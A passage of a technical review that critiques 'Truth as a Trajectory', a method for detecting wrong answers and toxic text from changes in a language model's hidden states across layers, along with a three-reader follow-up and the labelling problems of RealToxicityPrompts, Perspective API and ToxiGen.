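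None of these versions isolates the effect of the classifier's size. Training a small neural network on the probe's single hidden state would do that, and training an LSTM on the middle layer's hidden states for all tokens would show how much the extra tokens help a single-layer method. Without these controls, TaT's lead over the probe doesn't establish that changes between layers are more informative than hidden states.

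Using every token also makes it easy for TaT to measure length. In Llama, each additional token adds 32 steps to the sequence, and an LSTM can count steps in a single memory cell. All candidates for a question share the same question text, so any difference in length comes from the answers. In OpenBookQA, the shortest answer is right only 3.8% of the time, so a detector could gain some accuracy by using length. The single-layer probe has to infer length from one hidden state, which is harder.

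The version that discards order applies the same small network to each displacement, averages the results, and classifies the average with another small network. When trained and tested on the same benchmark, it scored about as well as TaT on ARC-Easy (89.9% against 89.1%) and OpenBookQA (89.0% against 90.8%). On benchmarks it wasn't trained on, it scored 3.6 to 6.1 points lower than TaT, depending on the training set. "Truth as a Trajectory" concludes that the order in which the updates build on one another carries information.

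That conclusion is too strong, because averaging also discards which layer each displacement came from. A displacement at layer 3 may mean something different from the same displacement at layer 28, regardless of what happened in between. Attaching the layer and token numbers to each displacement before averaging would separate the two explanations. The scoring may also differ for this version, since its in-distribution result on ARC-Challenge, 68.65%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions.

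### The case for displacements

Damirchi and colleagues chose displacements over hidden states because they wanted TaT to ignore wording. A hidden state contains large components that change little from layer to layer, many of them specific to the word or the prompt. A classifier may learn to rely on these components if they predict the label in its training data. Subtracting each layer's hidden state from the next layer's cancels whatever stayed the same.

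Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first identifies the word, the second reflects the model's processing of the answer, and the path across layers is (50, 1), (50, 3), (50, 2). The value 50 dominates all three hidden states. Subtracting each state from the next gives the displacements (0, 2) and (0, −1), which remove the 50 and leave only the changes in processing. "Truth as a Trajectory" describes a hidden state as showing that a feature is present and a displacement as showing that the model is writing it.

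Damirchi and colleagues also infer that the updates from different layers share a consistent frame of reference, because transformers apply some operations to each number separately. But these operations happen inside the feed-forward network, and a matrix mixes their results before the layer adds them to the residual stream, so the frame does not necessarily carry over. A shared frame also matters little for TaT, because the LSTM begins by applying its own matrices to each displacement.

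### What subtraction removes

Subtraction removes much less information than the example suggests, because a token's embedding and displacements are enough to rebuild its hidden state at any layer. TaT receives all the displacements, so its input lacks only each token's embedding.

A linear probe shows how little this can matter. Its score at layer m is w·h(m) + b. Here h(m) is the embedding h(0) plus the displacements d(0) to d(m−1), which gives:

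w·h(m) + b = w·h(0) + [w·d(0) + w·d(1) + … + w·d(m−1)] + b

The part in square brackets is a running total of weighted displacements, which an LSTM can keep at least approximately. In Llama, the missing part, w·h(0), depends only on the current token. If all the candidate answers end with a full stop, their last tokens have the same embedding, so w·h(0) adds the same amount to every score. The running total then ranks the candidates exactly as the probe would. A classifier of displacements can therefore use any surface cue that the probe's ranking relies on.

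Even the embeddings can probably be recovered from the displacements. The first token alone determines its first displacement. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 possible tokens, so one could compute this displacement for each of them and look for the match. Once the first token is known, the same search identifies the second, and so on through the text. The search fails only if two tokens produce the same displacement in the same context, which is very unlikely. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) similarly claims that different texts produce different hidden states, so the text can be recovered from them.

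Subtraction does not remove content that a layer adds after the embedding. If the word's 50 is absent from the embedding and the first layer writes it, the path might be (0, 1), (50, 1), (50, 3), (50, 2). The displacements are then (50, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −1), and the first still contains the 50. This must happen often, because attention copies information about earlier words into the current token's hidden state. After subtraction, such information appears only at the layer that writes it, instead of at that layer and every later one.

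Subtraction can still help. Training tends to find easy patterns first, and a value that dominates every step of the sequence is easier to exploit than one that appears in a single step out of 32, so it is reasonable to expect a classifier of displacements to rely less on persistent wording. However, subtraction does not guarantee that the wording is gone, and only experiments can establish what the classifier learns.

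The follow-up tested how much wording reaches the end of TaT's LSTM. A regression on the 256 numbers the LSTM outputs for a correct ARC-Challenge answer explained only 0.7% of the variation in a numerical summary of the answer's text, compared with 8.6% for a regression on the last token's hidden state at layer 14. This is good evidence that the trained LSTM passes on little of the vocabulary, though the summary may not reflect length or style. It is weak evidence about displacements, because the LSTM had compressed millions of numbers into 256 that it had learned to use to predict correctness. An LSTM trained on raw hidden states might discard just as much wording, and measuring that would show what subtraction contributes.

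### Raw hidden states against displacements

Damirchi and colleagues did compare the accuracy of two such LSTMs. They trained the same network on the full sequence of hidden states and on the full sequence of displacements, so the only difference was the subtraction:

| Training set | Hidden states, same benchmark | Displacements, same benchmark | Hidden states, other eight | Displacements, other eight |
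|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 84.9% | 82.2% | 83.6% | 79.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 90.8% | 89.1% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 87.2% | 90.8% | 69.9% | 76.8% |

Subtraction gave mixed results on unfamiliar benchmarks, where it should have helped if it removed misleading cues. Compared with the version without subtraction, displacements did worse by 4.3 points after training on ARC-Challenge, about the same after ARC-Easy, and better by 7.0 points after OpenBookQA. Their average lead of 0.8 points is too small to support a conclusion from three training sets, especially as the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. The version without subtraction also had the best out-of-distribution average for Llama on the reasoning benchmarks, 83.6%.

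The paper attributes the OpenBookQA result to its prompts, which include a relevant fact before the question. According to the paper, the LSTM trained on hidden states relied on the fact's wording, and this helped on OpenBookQA but hurt elsewhere. But that LSTM was also 3.6 points worse on OpenBookQA itself. The fact is the same for all four candidate answers, so it can't help the LSTM tell right answers from wrong ones unless the LSTM compares it with each answer. Ordinary variation between training runs would explain the result at least as well.

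In the same comparison on toxic text from an unfamiliar dataset, displacements did better than hidden states for three of four models, but the differences were at most 2.2 points. The evidence for subtracting consecutive layers' hidden states is therefore much weaker than the evidence for using all the layers. Hidden states from all layers did at least as well as displacements on two of the three reasoning benchmarks, which suggests that a detector might do better with both the displacements and some of the position information that subtraction makes harder to use.

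## Adding position back to motion

TaT's classifier receives the changes in the hidden states but not the hidden states themselves. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, an August 2026 follow-up from the same institute, argues that this leaves out important information, because the same change can mean different things from different starting points. It adds to TaT two small networks that receive a restricted view of the hidden states. On unfamiliar reasoning benchmarks, the combination did much better than TaT or a single-layer probe. Because the paper scores TaT and the probe by the same rule, it also provides the fairest comparison of the two so far.

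### The same step from two starting points

Suppose one number in a hidden state is positive when the model treats an answer as right and negative when it treats the answer as wrong. If a layer displaces this number by 2, −1 becomes 1 and the model now treats the answer as right, but −5 becomes −3 and the model still treats it as wrong.

The paper's illustration maps the hidden states of statements in two dimensions. The same statements land in different places depending on whether the preceding context supports or contradicts them. A separate study, *How Context Shapes Truth*, also found that context changes the geometry of a statement's truth representation, and changes it more when the context conflicts with what the model learned in training. These results show that context affects position, but not that identical displacements have different meanings, so the case for that claim depends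 mostly on whether adding position improves a detector.

An LSTM can also recover most of the position from TaT's input by adding up the displacements, so position isn't strictly missing. A more realistic claim is that an LSTM trained on a few thousand questions doesn't learn to do this well, and does better when it gets the position directly.

The researchers added back only part of the position. Giving the classifier the full hidden states would have been simplest, but they feared it would learn to rely on wording.

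### Three readers

The detector has three parts, which the paper calls readers. The motion reader is TaT's LSTM, unchanged.

The other two readers use only the answer's tokens and only six layers, which in Llama 3.1 8B are layers 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 of 32. They first divide each hidden state by its length:

u = h / ‖h‖

This turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). Hidden states grow longer with depth, so without this step the numbers from different layers would be on different scales. The paper calls u a "direction", meaning the hidden state's direction from the origin, not the direction in which the path is moving.

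The region reader takes the answer's last token and shrinks each of its six vectors from 4,096 numbers to 64. A small network turns the result into one short vector, which vector quantisation then replaces with the nearest entry in a list called a codebook. With a codebook of (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), for example, the vectors (3, 1) and (5, −1) both become (4, 0), and the difference between them is lost. The region reader's codebook has 128 entries, so it passes on at most seven bits of information about an answer.

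A network that ends in such a choice is hard to train because a tiny change to the vector usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the training algorithm gets no indication of which way to adjust the network. To get around this, *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) adjusted the network as if the replacement had not taken place, and added a penalty that keeps each vector close to its entry. The follow-up uses both techniques and gradually moves each entry towards the average of the vectors that map to it. A naive version ended up using only a handful of entries. Taking the initial entries from real data and replacing unused ones fixed this, and raised the variety of entries in use to the equivalent of about 50 equally common ones.

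The direction reader keeps finer distinctions. For each token of the answer, it shrinks each of the six vectors to eight numbers and passes all 48 through a small network. If the answer is longer than 64 tokens, it uses only the last 64. It then combines the network's output for the last token with the average output over these tokens.

A small final network combines the three readers' outputs into one score. The direction reader has about 38,000 learned parameters and the region reader has 277,000, compared with 4.7 million for the motion reader.

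### Training on pairs

The detector learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. Training pushes the right answer's score, s⁺, above the wrong answer's score, s⁻. A common loss for this purpose is:

log(1 + e^−(s⁺ − s⁻))

The loss is 0.31 when the right answer scores 1 higher than the wrong one and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. The loss depends only on this difference, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same loss as scores of −3 and −4. Anything that raises the scores of all of a question's candidates equally, such as an easy topic, has no effect.

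This suits the test, in which the detector selects the candidate with the highest score, but it also means that scores aren't comparable across questions. A right answer could score −3 on one question while a wrong answer scores 1 on another.

### TaT and the probe under one scoring rule

The researchers trained each method on one of six benchmarks, using at most 10,000 questions, and tested it on all six plus MMLU and Story Cloze. They chose the probe's layer using validation questions from the training benchmark, which led to a layer between 13 and 16 every time. All the results are selection accuracies. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B over the seven benchmarks that each detector did not train on:

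| Training set | Probe | TaT | All three readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1% | 63.2% | 75.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 64.0% | 67.0% | 73.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.1% | 65.7% | 72.7% |
| SocialIQA | 55.3% | 62.6% | 72.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 56.0% | 60.8% | 70.4% |
| HellaSwag | 45.6% | 58.2% | 66.7% |

TaT beat the probe by 3 to 13 points for five of the six training sets. The exception was ARC-Challenge, TaT's best training set in the original paper. The full detector beat both methods on every benchmark except MMLU after training on HellaSwag.

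The re-run also supports the suspicion that Damirchi and colleagues scored TaT by selection and the probe by per-candidate accuracy. On Story Cloze, the probe's average over these six training sets was 65.0% in the original paper and 86.1% in the re-run, while TaT's barely changed, from 89.1% to 88.6%. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the probe's 21-point jump, since the original probe used the middle layer and the new ones are at or just below it. Scoring the probe by selection would easily explain the jump, because selection accuracy on a two-option test can be much higher than per-candidate accuracy. Most of TaT's original lead on Story Cloze was therefore probably an artefact of the scoring difference, but its smaller lead in the re-run extends to benchmarks where the original paper found almost none.

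That lead doesn't carry over to other models. Averaged over three training sets and all eight benchmarks, the results were:

| Model | Probe | TaT | All three readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.8% | 68.6% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.1% | 71.6% | 82.2% |

TaT and the probe tied overall on Qwen2.5-14B, but their scores differed widely depending on the training set. TaT scored 11 points lower than the probe after training on ARC-Challenge and 13 points higher after training on CommonsenseQA. Whether displacements transfer better than a single hidden state seems to depend on the model and the training data. Using both helps much more consistently.

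### The original TaT did better

The re-run's averages can't be set directly beside the original ones. The original paper tested on BoolQ and CosmosQA, which the follow-up replaced with MMLU, and the original probe's scores probably use a different metric. But seven benchmarks appear in both papers, and TaT's original scores fit selection accuracy. That allows a rough comparison over the six shared benchmarks that each detector did not train on:

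| Training set | TaT, original | TaT, re-run | All three readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.2% | 65.9% | 78.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 76.2% | 70.0% | 77.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 74.7% | 63.5% | 73.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.5% | 68.7% | 76.4% |
| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 61.2% | 71.5% |
| SocialIQA | 65.9% | 65.8% | 75.9% |

On average, the three-reader detector beats the re-run TaT by 9.7 points and the original TaT by only 3.1. With ARC-Challenge as the training set, where the paper reports its largest improvement over TaT, the lead over the original is 1.4 points. On ARC-Challenge itself, the original TaT scored 82.2%, higher than the three-reader detector (74.2%) and the re-run (62.2%).

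Differences in training could explain some of this gap. Damirchi and colleagues chose the learning rate and LSTM size separately for each training set, whereas the follow-up used one recipe throughout. The original TaT also estimated the probability that each candidate was valid, while the re-run apparently trained on pairs. A recipe that suits the larger detector might not suit TaT alone. Bad luck in one training run is a less likely explanation, because TaT did about equally badly on ARC-Challenge's questions and similar ones at three different sizes.

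Yet for SocialIQA the two papers' TaT results agree within 1.2 points on every shared benchmark. A poor recipe would be unlikely to lower results so much after training on ARC-Challenge and not at all after training on SocialIQA. The original ARC-Challenge classifier also scored an implausible 96.9% on BoolQ, so the original evaluation may have been faulty. The follow-up dropped BoolQ and doesn't mention the discrepancy. Running the original and new code on the same saved hidden states would show which figures to trust.

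### Which reader does the work

After training on ARC-Challenge, the motion reader alone averaged 63.1% over the eight reasoning benchmarks. Adding the region reader raised the average to 72.1%, adding the direction reader instead raised it to 74.2%, and adding both raised it to 75.3%. Either view of position therefore helps a lot, but adding both improves the average by only 1.1 points over adding just the direction reader.

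The researchers also trained a variant in which each reader produces its own score, so that they could test the readers one at a time:

| Benchmark | Motion | Direction | Region | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 59.4% | 73.2% | 64.7% | 75.1% |
| Story Cloze | 81.6% | 94.8% | 90.5% | 96.1% |

The direction reader has less than 1% of the detector's learned numbers, but by itself it scores within two points of the combination. This makes it doubtful that position mainly helps the detector interpret motion. If it did, position without motion should be much less useful. The obvious next test would be to train a detector without the motion reader, which the paper doesn't do. It also omits the original paper's LSTM trained on full hidden states, which did better than displacements on two of three training sets and is the simplest way to give a classifier both position and order.

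Surprisingly, seven bits from the region reader can add nine points. The codebook is trained with the rest of the detector to pick out right answers, so its entries may represent rough levels of correctness more than positions. To test the regions, the researchers labelled each one "right" or "wrong" by majority vote. These labels classified 88.2% of Story Cloze endings correctly, where chance is 50% and Schwartz and colleagues got 64.5% from style alone when judging endings separately. On FACTOR-expert, a test of factual errors, the labels reached 76.1%, just above the 75% from calling every answer wrong. The researchers don't say whether the votes came from separate examples. If they didn't, even meaningless regions would score at least 75%.

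Regions could also reflect an answer's content. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four models 2,256 factual questions and found that questions that received the same answer converged on a shared region. Such regions would help little in detecting errors on a new subject, so the Story Cloze result suggests that the codebook contains something more general.

### Size, normalisation and depth

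Three experiments tested simpler explanations for the gain. The first tested whether extra parameters were responsible by enlarging the motion reader. Quadrupling its memory cells raised TaT's average over four reasoning benchmarks from 64.9% to only 65.4%. The standard three-reader detector scored 75.6% with a fifth as many parameters, so size doesn't explain the gain.

The second experiment tested whether the improvement came from dividing by length. The researchers scaled TaT's input displacements to a length of 1, which lowered its average by 11 points after training on ARC-Challenge and made no difference after training on ARC-Easy. Normalising displacements therefore doesn't help, but the position readers normalise hidden states instead. The direct test is to give those readers hidden states at their full length, which the researchers report did worse in early runs, though they give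 no figures.

The third experiment changed which layers the position readers use. Averaged over the eight reasoning benchmarks, the detector scored:

| Layers for the position readers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Six from the early third | 63.7% |
| Six from the middle third | 75.6% |
| Six from the late third | 69.5% |
| The paper's usual six (8 to 28) | 72.6% |
| All 32 | 74.0% |

Position from the early layers adds only 0.6 points to the motion reader's 63.1%. The early-layer version also concentrates on the answer's tokens, so that alone can't explain the gain from other layers. The middle layers did three points better than the paper's usual layers, but the researchers sensibly kept the usual ones because they had chosen them before seeing these results. The difference may not mean much, because a change in training configuration shifted the usual layers' average by nearly as much, from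 75.1% in the main results to 72.6% when retrained for this experiment.

### Factual errors

The follow-up tested the same detectors, without further training, on factual errors from the FACTOR benchmark. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, built FACTOR by taking sentences from real texts and having a language model write three versions of each, all with an error. One original sentence gives 1985 as the year a judge named Donne became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu, and one of its false versions changes the year to 1987. FACTOR has 2,994 items from Wikipedia, 1,036 from news and 236 from expert answers to questions.

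VitaminC tests whether evidence supports a claim. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) collected pairs of sentences from before and after a factual edit to Wikipedia. One edit raised the figure for Toyota's Prius sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the claim that sales were below 5 million is true according to the old sentence and false according to the new one. The claim's wording alone therefore isn't enough to judge it.

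These are the results on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the three training sets that transferred best on reasoning. The last column is the accuracy from choosing the candidate whose words the language model itself finds most probable:

| Test | Probe | TaT | All three readers | Model's own likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 30.0% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.9% |
| FACTOR, news | 31.2% | 44.9% | 58.2% | 72.3% |
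| FACTOR, expert | 55.5% | 50.8% | 69.5% | 74.6% |
| VitaminC | 62.3% | 57.6% | 67.1% | 65.1% |

The three-reader detector had the highest average of the trained methods on all four tests. The paper concludes that it detects correctness in general, not just correct reasoning. On FACTOR, however, scoring sentences by likelihood is much simpler and does better. Muhlgay and colleagues designed the benchmark to be scored this way. Each false version differs only slightly from a real sentence, so the falsehood will often be an unlikely phrase. Llama may also have seen some of the real sentences in training, which would make them more probable.

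A detector could score well on FACTOR by responding to how expected an answer is, but this can't fully explain the gains from adding position. Position adds the most on HellaSwag (20 points after training on ARC-Challenge), where likelihood also works well. But it still adds 16.5 points on OpenBookQA, where likelihood picks the right answer only 50.6% of the time. Measuring how closely the detector's scores follow the model's likelihoods would help to show how much expectedness contributes.

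On the reasoning benchmarks, the detector averages 73.1% over all six training sets, 18 points above the likelihood baseline. That lead depends on the baseline being weak. Using likelihood, Llama scored 57.6% on ARC-Easy in the follow-up, compared with 78.5% in the original paper.

The VitaminC result is harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about the chance level. It gives chance as 25%, which would mean four candidates per item. But it also reports that labeling every VitaminC candidate as wrong gives 54.4% accuracy. If each item has one right candidate, there are about 2.2 candidates per item on average and chance is at least 45%, which makes the 67.1% result much less impressive.

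The same problem affects the claim that the readers complement each other. At least one of the three was right on 86.2% of VitaminC items, 21 points above their combined score, which the paper takes as a sign of unused information. But if three people guessed at random on two-option questions, at least one of them would be right 87.5% of the time.

### How much wording gets through

The paper's last control asks whether the position readers pass on the wording of an answer. The researchers used the same regression as for TaT's LSTM, predicting a numerical summary of the text for 1,172 correct ARC-Challenge answers. In a second test, they checked whether answers with similar outputs also had similar wording, where 1 means no more similar than random pairs:

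| Source | Numbers | Variation in wording explained | Similarity of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at layer 14, average over answer | 4,096 | 19.1% | 3.13 |
| Hidden state at layer 14, last token | 4,096 | 8.6% | 2.26 |
| Motion reader | 256 | 0.7% | 1.01 |
| Direction reader | 32 | 0.9% | 1.32 |
| Region reader | 32 | below 0 | 1.05 |

The paper concludes that the readers restore location and not wording. But the comparison is uneven, because the hidden state is a probe's input, while the other rows are the outputs of trained networks. A probe reduces the hidden state's 4,096 numbers to a single score, which would reveal very little about an answer's vocabulary even if the probe had used vocabulary to compute it. The different sizes are also a problem, and *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) advises comparing representations of the same size where possible.

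A low percentage is also poor evidence that the wording is absent. The result in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* holds, under mild assumptions, even when only the last token's final hidden state is used, and in billions of comparisons across six models, no two texts had the same state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the remaining difficulty as computing the text efficiently. If a state that may contain the whole text explains only 8.6% of the variation in this test, the test misses most of what the state contains. More generally, *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed linear probe shows only that a property isn't linearly readable at that point.

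The guarantee is firmer for the region reader, which has only 128 possible outputs and so can't identify 1,172 different answers, whatever it learned. But a detector needs very little capacity to exploit a surface cue, because one bit is enough to record whether an answer is long or sounds carefully written.

The depth experiment is better evidence on this point. Early layers represent an answer's wording most directly, but adding them to the position readers' input raised the score by less than a point. Simple vocabulary cues therefore can't explain the gain from the middle layers, although cues that take more processing to extract, such as style or general plausibility, still could.

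## Toxic text: wording against intent

Offensive words and hostile intent often occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one a detector has learned to recognise. A news report that a court fined a man for shouting "dirty foreigner" at a bus driver contains a slur but isn't abusive. "Families like theirs always drag a neighbourhood down" is hostile, though none of its words are offensive. A detector that relies on offensive words would wrongly flag the news report and miss the remark about families.

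Damirchi and colleagues claim that TaT separates toxic vocabulary from toxic intent better than a single-layer probe does. They argue that displacements reflect how a model processes words rather than which words it has read. They trained TaT on RealToxicityPrompts and tested it on ToxiGen. It scored well, but the labels in both datasets have serious faults.

### RealToxicityPrompts

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built a dataset to measure how easily language models produce toxic text, not to train detectors. They collected sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored each one with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Toxic sentences are rare online, so they took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. They cut each sentence in half, into a "prompt"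 and a "continuation", and scored the halves separately. About 22% of the prompts scored at least 0.5, their threshold for "toxic".

Five language models continued each prompt 25 times. For 1,225 prompts, every model produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity, and these prompts make up the "challenging" subset. The name is misleading in research on detectors because these prompts are not hard to classify. Many are openly toxic. The innocuous ones often stop at an opening quotation mark or partway through a phrase, after words like "full of".

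The dataset is still used for its original purpose. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, gave 1,200 of its toxic prompts to models before and after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. The average toxicity of the output, again scored by Perspective, rose from 18% to 42%.

### What Perspective gets wrong

Perspective publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. However, the annotators who labelled its training data could mark a comment as toxic if it met either half of this definition, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool. Perspective also scores each text without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what it replies to.

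Many of Perspective's known errors come from relying on wording. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to "I am a gay man". Perspective has also flagged replies that argue against hate, and slurs that members of a group use among themselves. It has missed hate that depends on background knowledge. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues warned about its bias towards offensive words. When three of them judged text, they agreed with Perspective 88% of the time on 100 web documents and 80% of the time on text written by GPT-2.

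The labels also depend on when someone ran the classifier, because Jigsaw retrained it without numbering the versions. A later version relabeled about 10,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, so roughly one prompt in ten changed its label and the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Re-scoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a popular toxicity benchmark.

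Nobody will be able to repeat such a check once Perspective API shuts down. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but the archive can't provide scores for new text.

This matters for TaT because a detector trained on Perspective's scores learns to imitate Perspective. If Perspective flags a quoted slur, the training label is wrong, and a detector that correctly recognised the quotation would be penalised.

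### ToxiGen

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen* to provide examples of hate that classifiers miss. They used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements, half of them meant to be toxic, about 13 minority groups. For each group, they gathered 20 to 50 harmless example sentences, starting from blogs and news articles, and a similar set of hateful ones, starting from hate forums and Reddit. They showed GPT-3 several examples of one kind, and it wrote another like them. By their count, 98.2% of the statements are "implicit", meaning they contain no word from a list of profanities and slurs.

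About 5% of the statements come from a second method called ALICE, which chooses words partly to mislead HateBERT, a classifier of abusive language. Each possible next word gets the score:

½ log p(word) + ½ log p(wrong class)

Here p(word) is GPT-3's probability for the word, and p(wrong class) is HateBERT's probability for the opposite of the label once that word is added to the text. Suppose the examples are hateful and GPT-3 gives two words probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. If HateBERT's probability of "benign" is 0.1 with the first word and 0.6 with the second, the scores are −1.6 and −1.1, so ALICE ranks the second word higher. The result should be a hateful statement that HateBERT classifies as benign or, if the examples are harmless, a harmless statement that it classifies as hateful.

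Each statement has the same label as the examples in GPT-3's prompt. To check these labels, Hartvigsen and colleagues generated one statement with ALICE and one without it from each of 125 prompts, then had people rate them. Without ALICE, people agreed with 95.2% of the "benign" labels but only 67.7% of the "toxic" ones. With ALICE, they agreed with 92.1% of the "benign" labels and 40.3% of the "toxic" ones. Steering GPT-3 towards text that HateBERT classifies as benign often made the text less hateful, instead of only hiding the hate.

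According to the paper's abstract, annotators labelled 94.5% of toxic examples as hate speech. Those examples seem to be statements that the annotators had already judged toxic, so the figure doesn't validate the labels.

ToxiGen also has a test set of 792 statements with human ratings. Annotators rated 30.2% of them harmful and 4% ambiguous. Each statement had three annotators, and all three agreed on its category in only 55% of cases.

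### TaT's results

Damirchi and colleagues trained three detectors on RealToxicityPrompts for each of four language models. The linear probe reads one hidden state, while the two LSTMs read every token at every layer, one as hidden states and the other as displacements. These are the accuracies:

| Language model | Detector | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts, standard | RealToxicityPrompts, challenging |
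|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Linear probe | 79.6% | 77.9% | 95.8% |
| | LSTM, hidden states | 82.0% | 82.2% | 97.9% |
| | LSTM, displacements (TaT) | 84.2% | 79.4% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Linear probe | 72.6% | 76.5% | 95.2% |
| | LSTM, hidden states | 83.5% | 87.6% | 98.8% |
| | LSTM, displacements (TaT) | 82.3% | 85.2% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | Linear probe | 75.2% | 77.9% | 94.5% |
| | LSTM, hidden states | 81.9% | 86.6% | 98.9% |
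| | LSTM, displacements (TaT) | 82.3% | 79.4% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Linear probe | 62.2% | 75.2% | 91.2% |
| | LSTM, hidden states | 80.2% | 87.1% | 98.8% |
| | LSTM, displacements (TaT) | 81.4% | 77.7% | 95.1% |

On ToxiGen, TaT beat the probe for every model, by 4.6 to 19.2 points, but so did the LSTM trained on hidden states, by 2.4 to 18.0 points. Nearly all of TaT's advantage over the probe therefore comes from the extra layers, extra tokens and larger classifier that both LSTMs use. Using displacements instead of hidden states improved results by 0.4 to 2.2 points for three models and worsened them by 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-14B, for an average gain of 0.7 points. The paper's caption describes TaT as "consistently" generalising best to ToxiGen, despite the Qwen2.5-14B result.

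On RealToxicityPrompts itself, hidden states did better than displacements for all four models, by up to 9.4 points on the standard set. Damirchi and colleagues say the pattern arises because hidden states lead a classifier to overfit to the toxic vocabulary in its training data. This is possible, since the hidden-state LSTM's better fit to Perspective's labels didn't help it on ToxiGen. However, ToxiGen contains almost no toxic vocabulary, so a detector that depended heavily on such words should do very badly on it, and this LSTM still scored 80% to 84%.

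Every detector did better on the challenging set than on the standard one, as expected if many challenging prompts are openly toxic. TaT's low score on the challenging set with Qwen3-30B is therefore surprising, and the paper doesn't discuss it. The accuracies on that set all correspond to whole numbers of correct verdicts on 1,199 prompts, so TaT got 148 wrong, compared with 66 for the probe and 13 for the other LSTM.

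### How good is 84%?

The ToxiGen scores are hard to interpret because Damirchi and colleagues don't say which labels they used. They probably didn't use the 792-statement test set, because some of their scores differ by only 0.06 points, and a single statement in that set would change a score by 0.13 points.

In the check of ordinary generation, people's judgements matched 102 of the 125 labels taken from GPT-3's prompts. If the TaT experiments used labels of this kind, a detector that always agreed with people would score about 82%, and one with a perfect score would disagree with people on about 18% of the texts. TaT scored between 81% and 84%. The check is too small to determine the 82% figure precisely, but at scores near it, a gain of a point or two could easily come from predicting GPT-3's prompts better and people's judgements worse.

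If the labels came from humans, harmless statements probably outnumber harmful ones. In the 792-statement set, a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 70% of the time. TaT would still be clearly better, but the Qwen3-32B probe, at 62%, would be worse.

The standard RealToxicityPrompts scores have a similar problem. If the labels came from the prompts alone, a classifier that never flagged anything would score 78%, and the probes would have learned essentially nothing. If the labels came from whole sentences, about half the sentences would be toxic, and the same scores would be respectable. The paper's one sample text is a complete sentence, which suggests that the labels came from whole sentences.

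### The comparisons that are missing

ToxiGen tests only half of the claim about intent. It contains hostile statements without rude words but very few harmless statements with them, because 98.2% of its statements have no rude words. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that TaT recognises a quoted slur as a quotation.

The simplest baseline would flag every statement that contains a word from a fixed list. ToxiGen's statistics suggest that it would catch only 3% of the toxic statements and so score about 51% on the dataset's prompt labels. If Damirchi and colleagues used these labels, all three detectors, including the linear probe, rely on more than obvious vocabulary. That would weaken the contrast between the probe as a detector of wording and TaT as a detector of intent.

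The detectors could still be using other features of the text. ToxiGen has equal numbers of toxic and benign statements for each minority group, so the group a statement mentions does little to predict its label. Length is also a weak cue, since benign statements average 90 characters and toxic ones 87. Style is a more likely cue, because GPT-3 imitated news and blogs for the benign statements and hate forums and Reddit for the toxic ones. A detector trained on web text could have learned to associate forum style with toxicity.

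An ordinary text classifier would show how well such features work on their own. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested HateBERT and a classifier based on RoBERTa, another small language model, on the human-rated statements. Before any training on ToxiGen, both had an AUROC of 0.57, barely above chance. After training on it, they reached 0.96 and 0.93. The low initial scores suggest that older classifiers transfer badly to ToxiGen, though ALICE generated some of the statements specifically to fool HateBERT. The scores after training show that the text contains plenty of information about the label. A fair baseline for TaT would be a current text classifier trained on the same RealToxicityPrompts labels. Another would be to ask the language model itself whether each statement is toxic. The TaT paper reports neither.

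Matched pairs of sentences would test most directly whether a detector responds to intent. In one set, both sentences would contain the same slur, but one would use it as an insult and the other would quote or condemn it. In a second set, a harmless statement would become a hostile one about the same group, with most of the words unchanged. A detector that responds to intent would score the insult well above the quotation, rather than giving both similar scores because they share a slur. TaT might pass such a test, but nobody has published the result.

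### Toxic directions and toxic words

Even a detector that passed this test would not show that the model uses the information about intent in its hidden states. Researchers test for causation by changing a model's internal values and measuring how its output changes.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, argue that the directions found by probes may predict toxicity without causing it. Their method looks for directions that affect the output:

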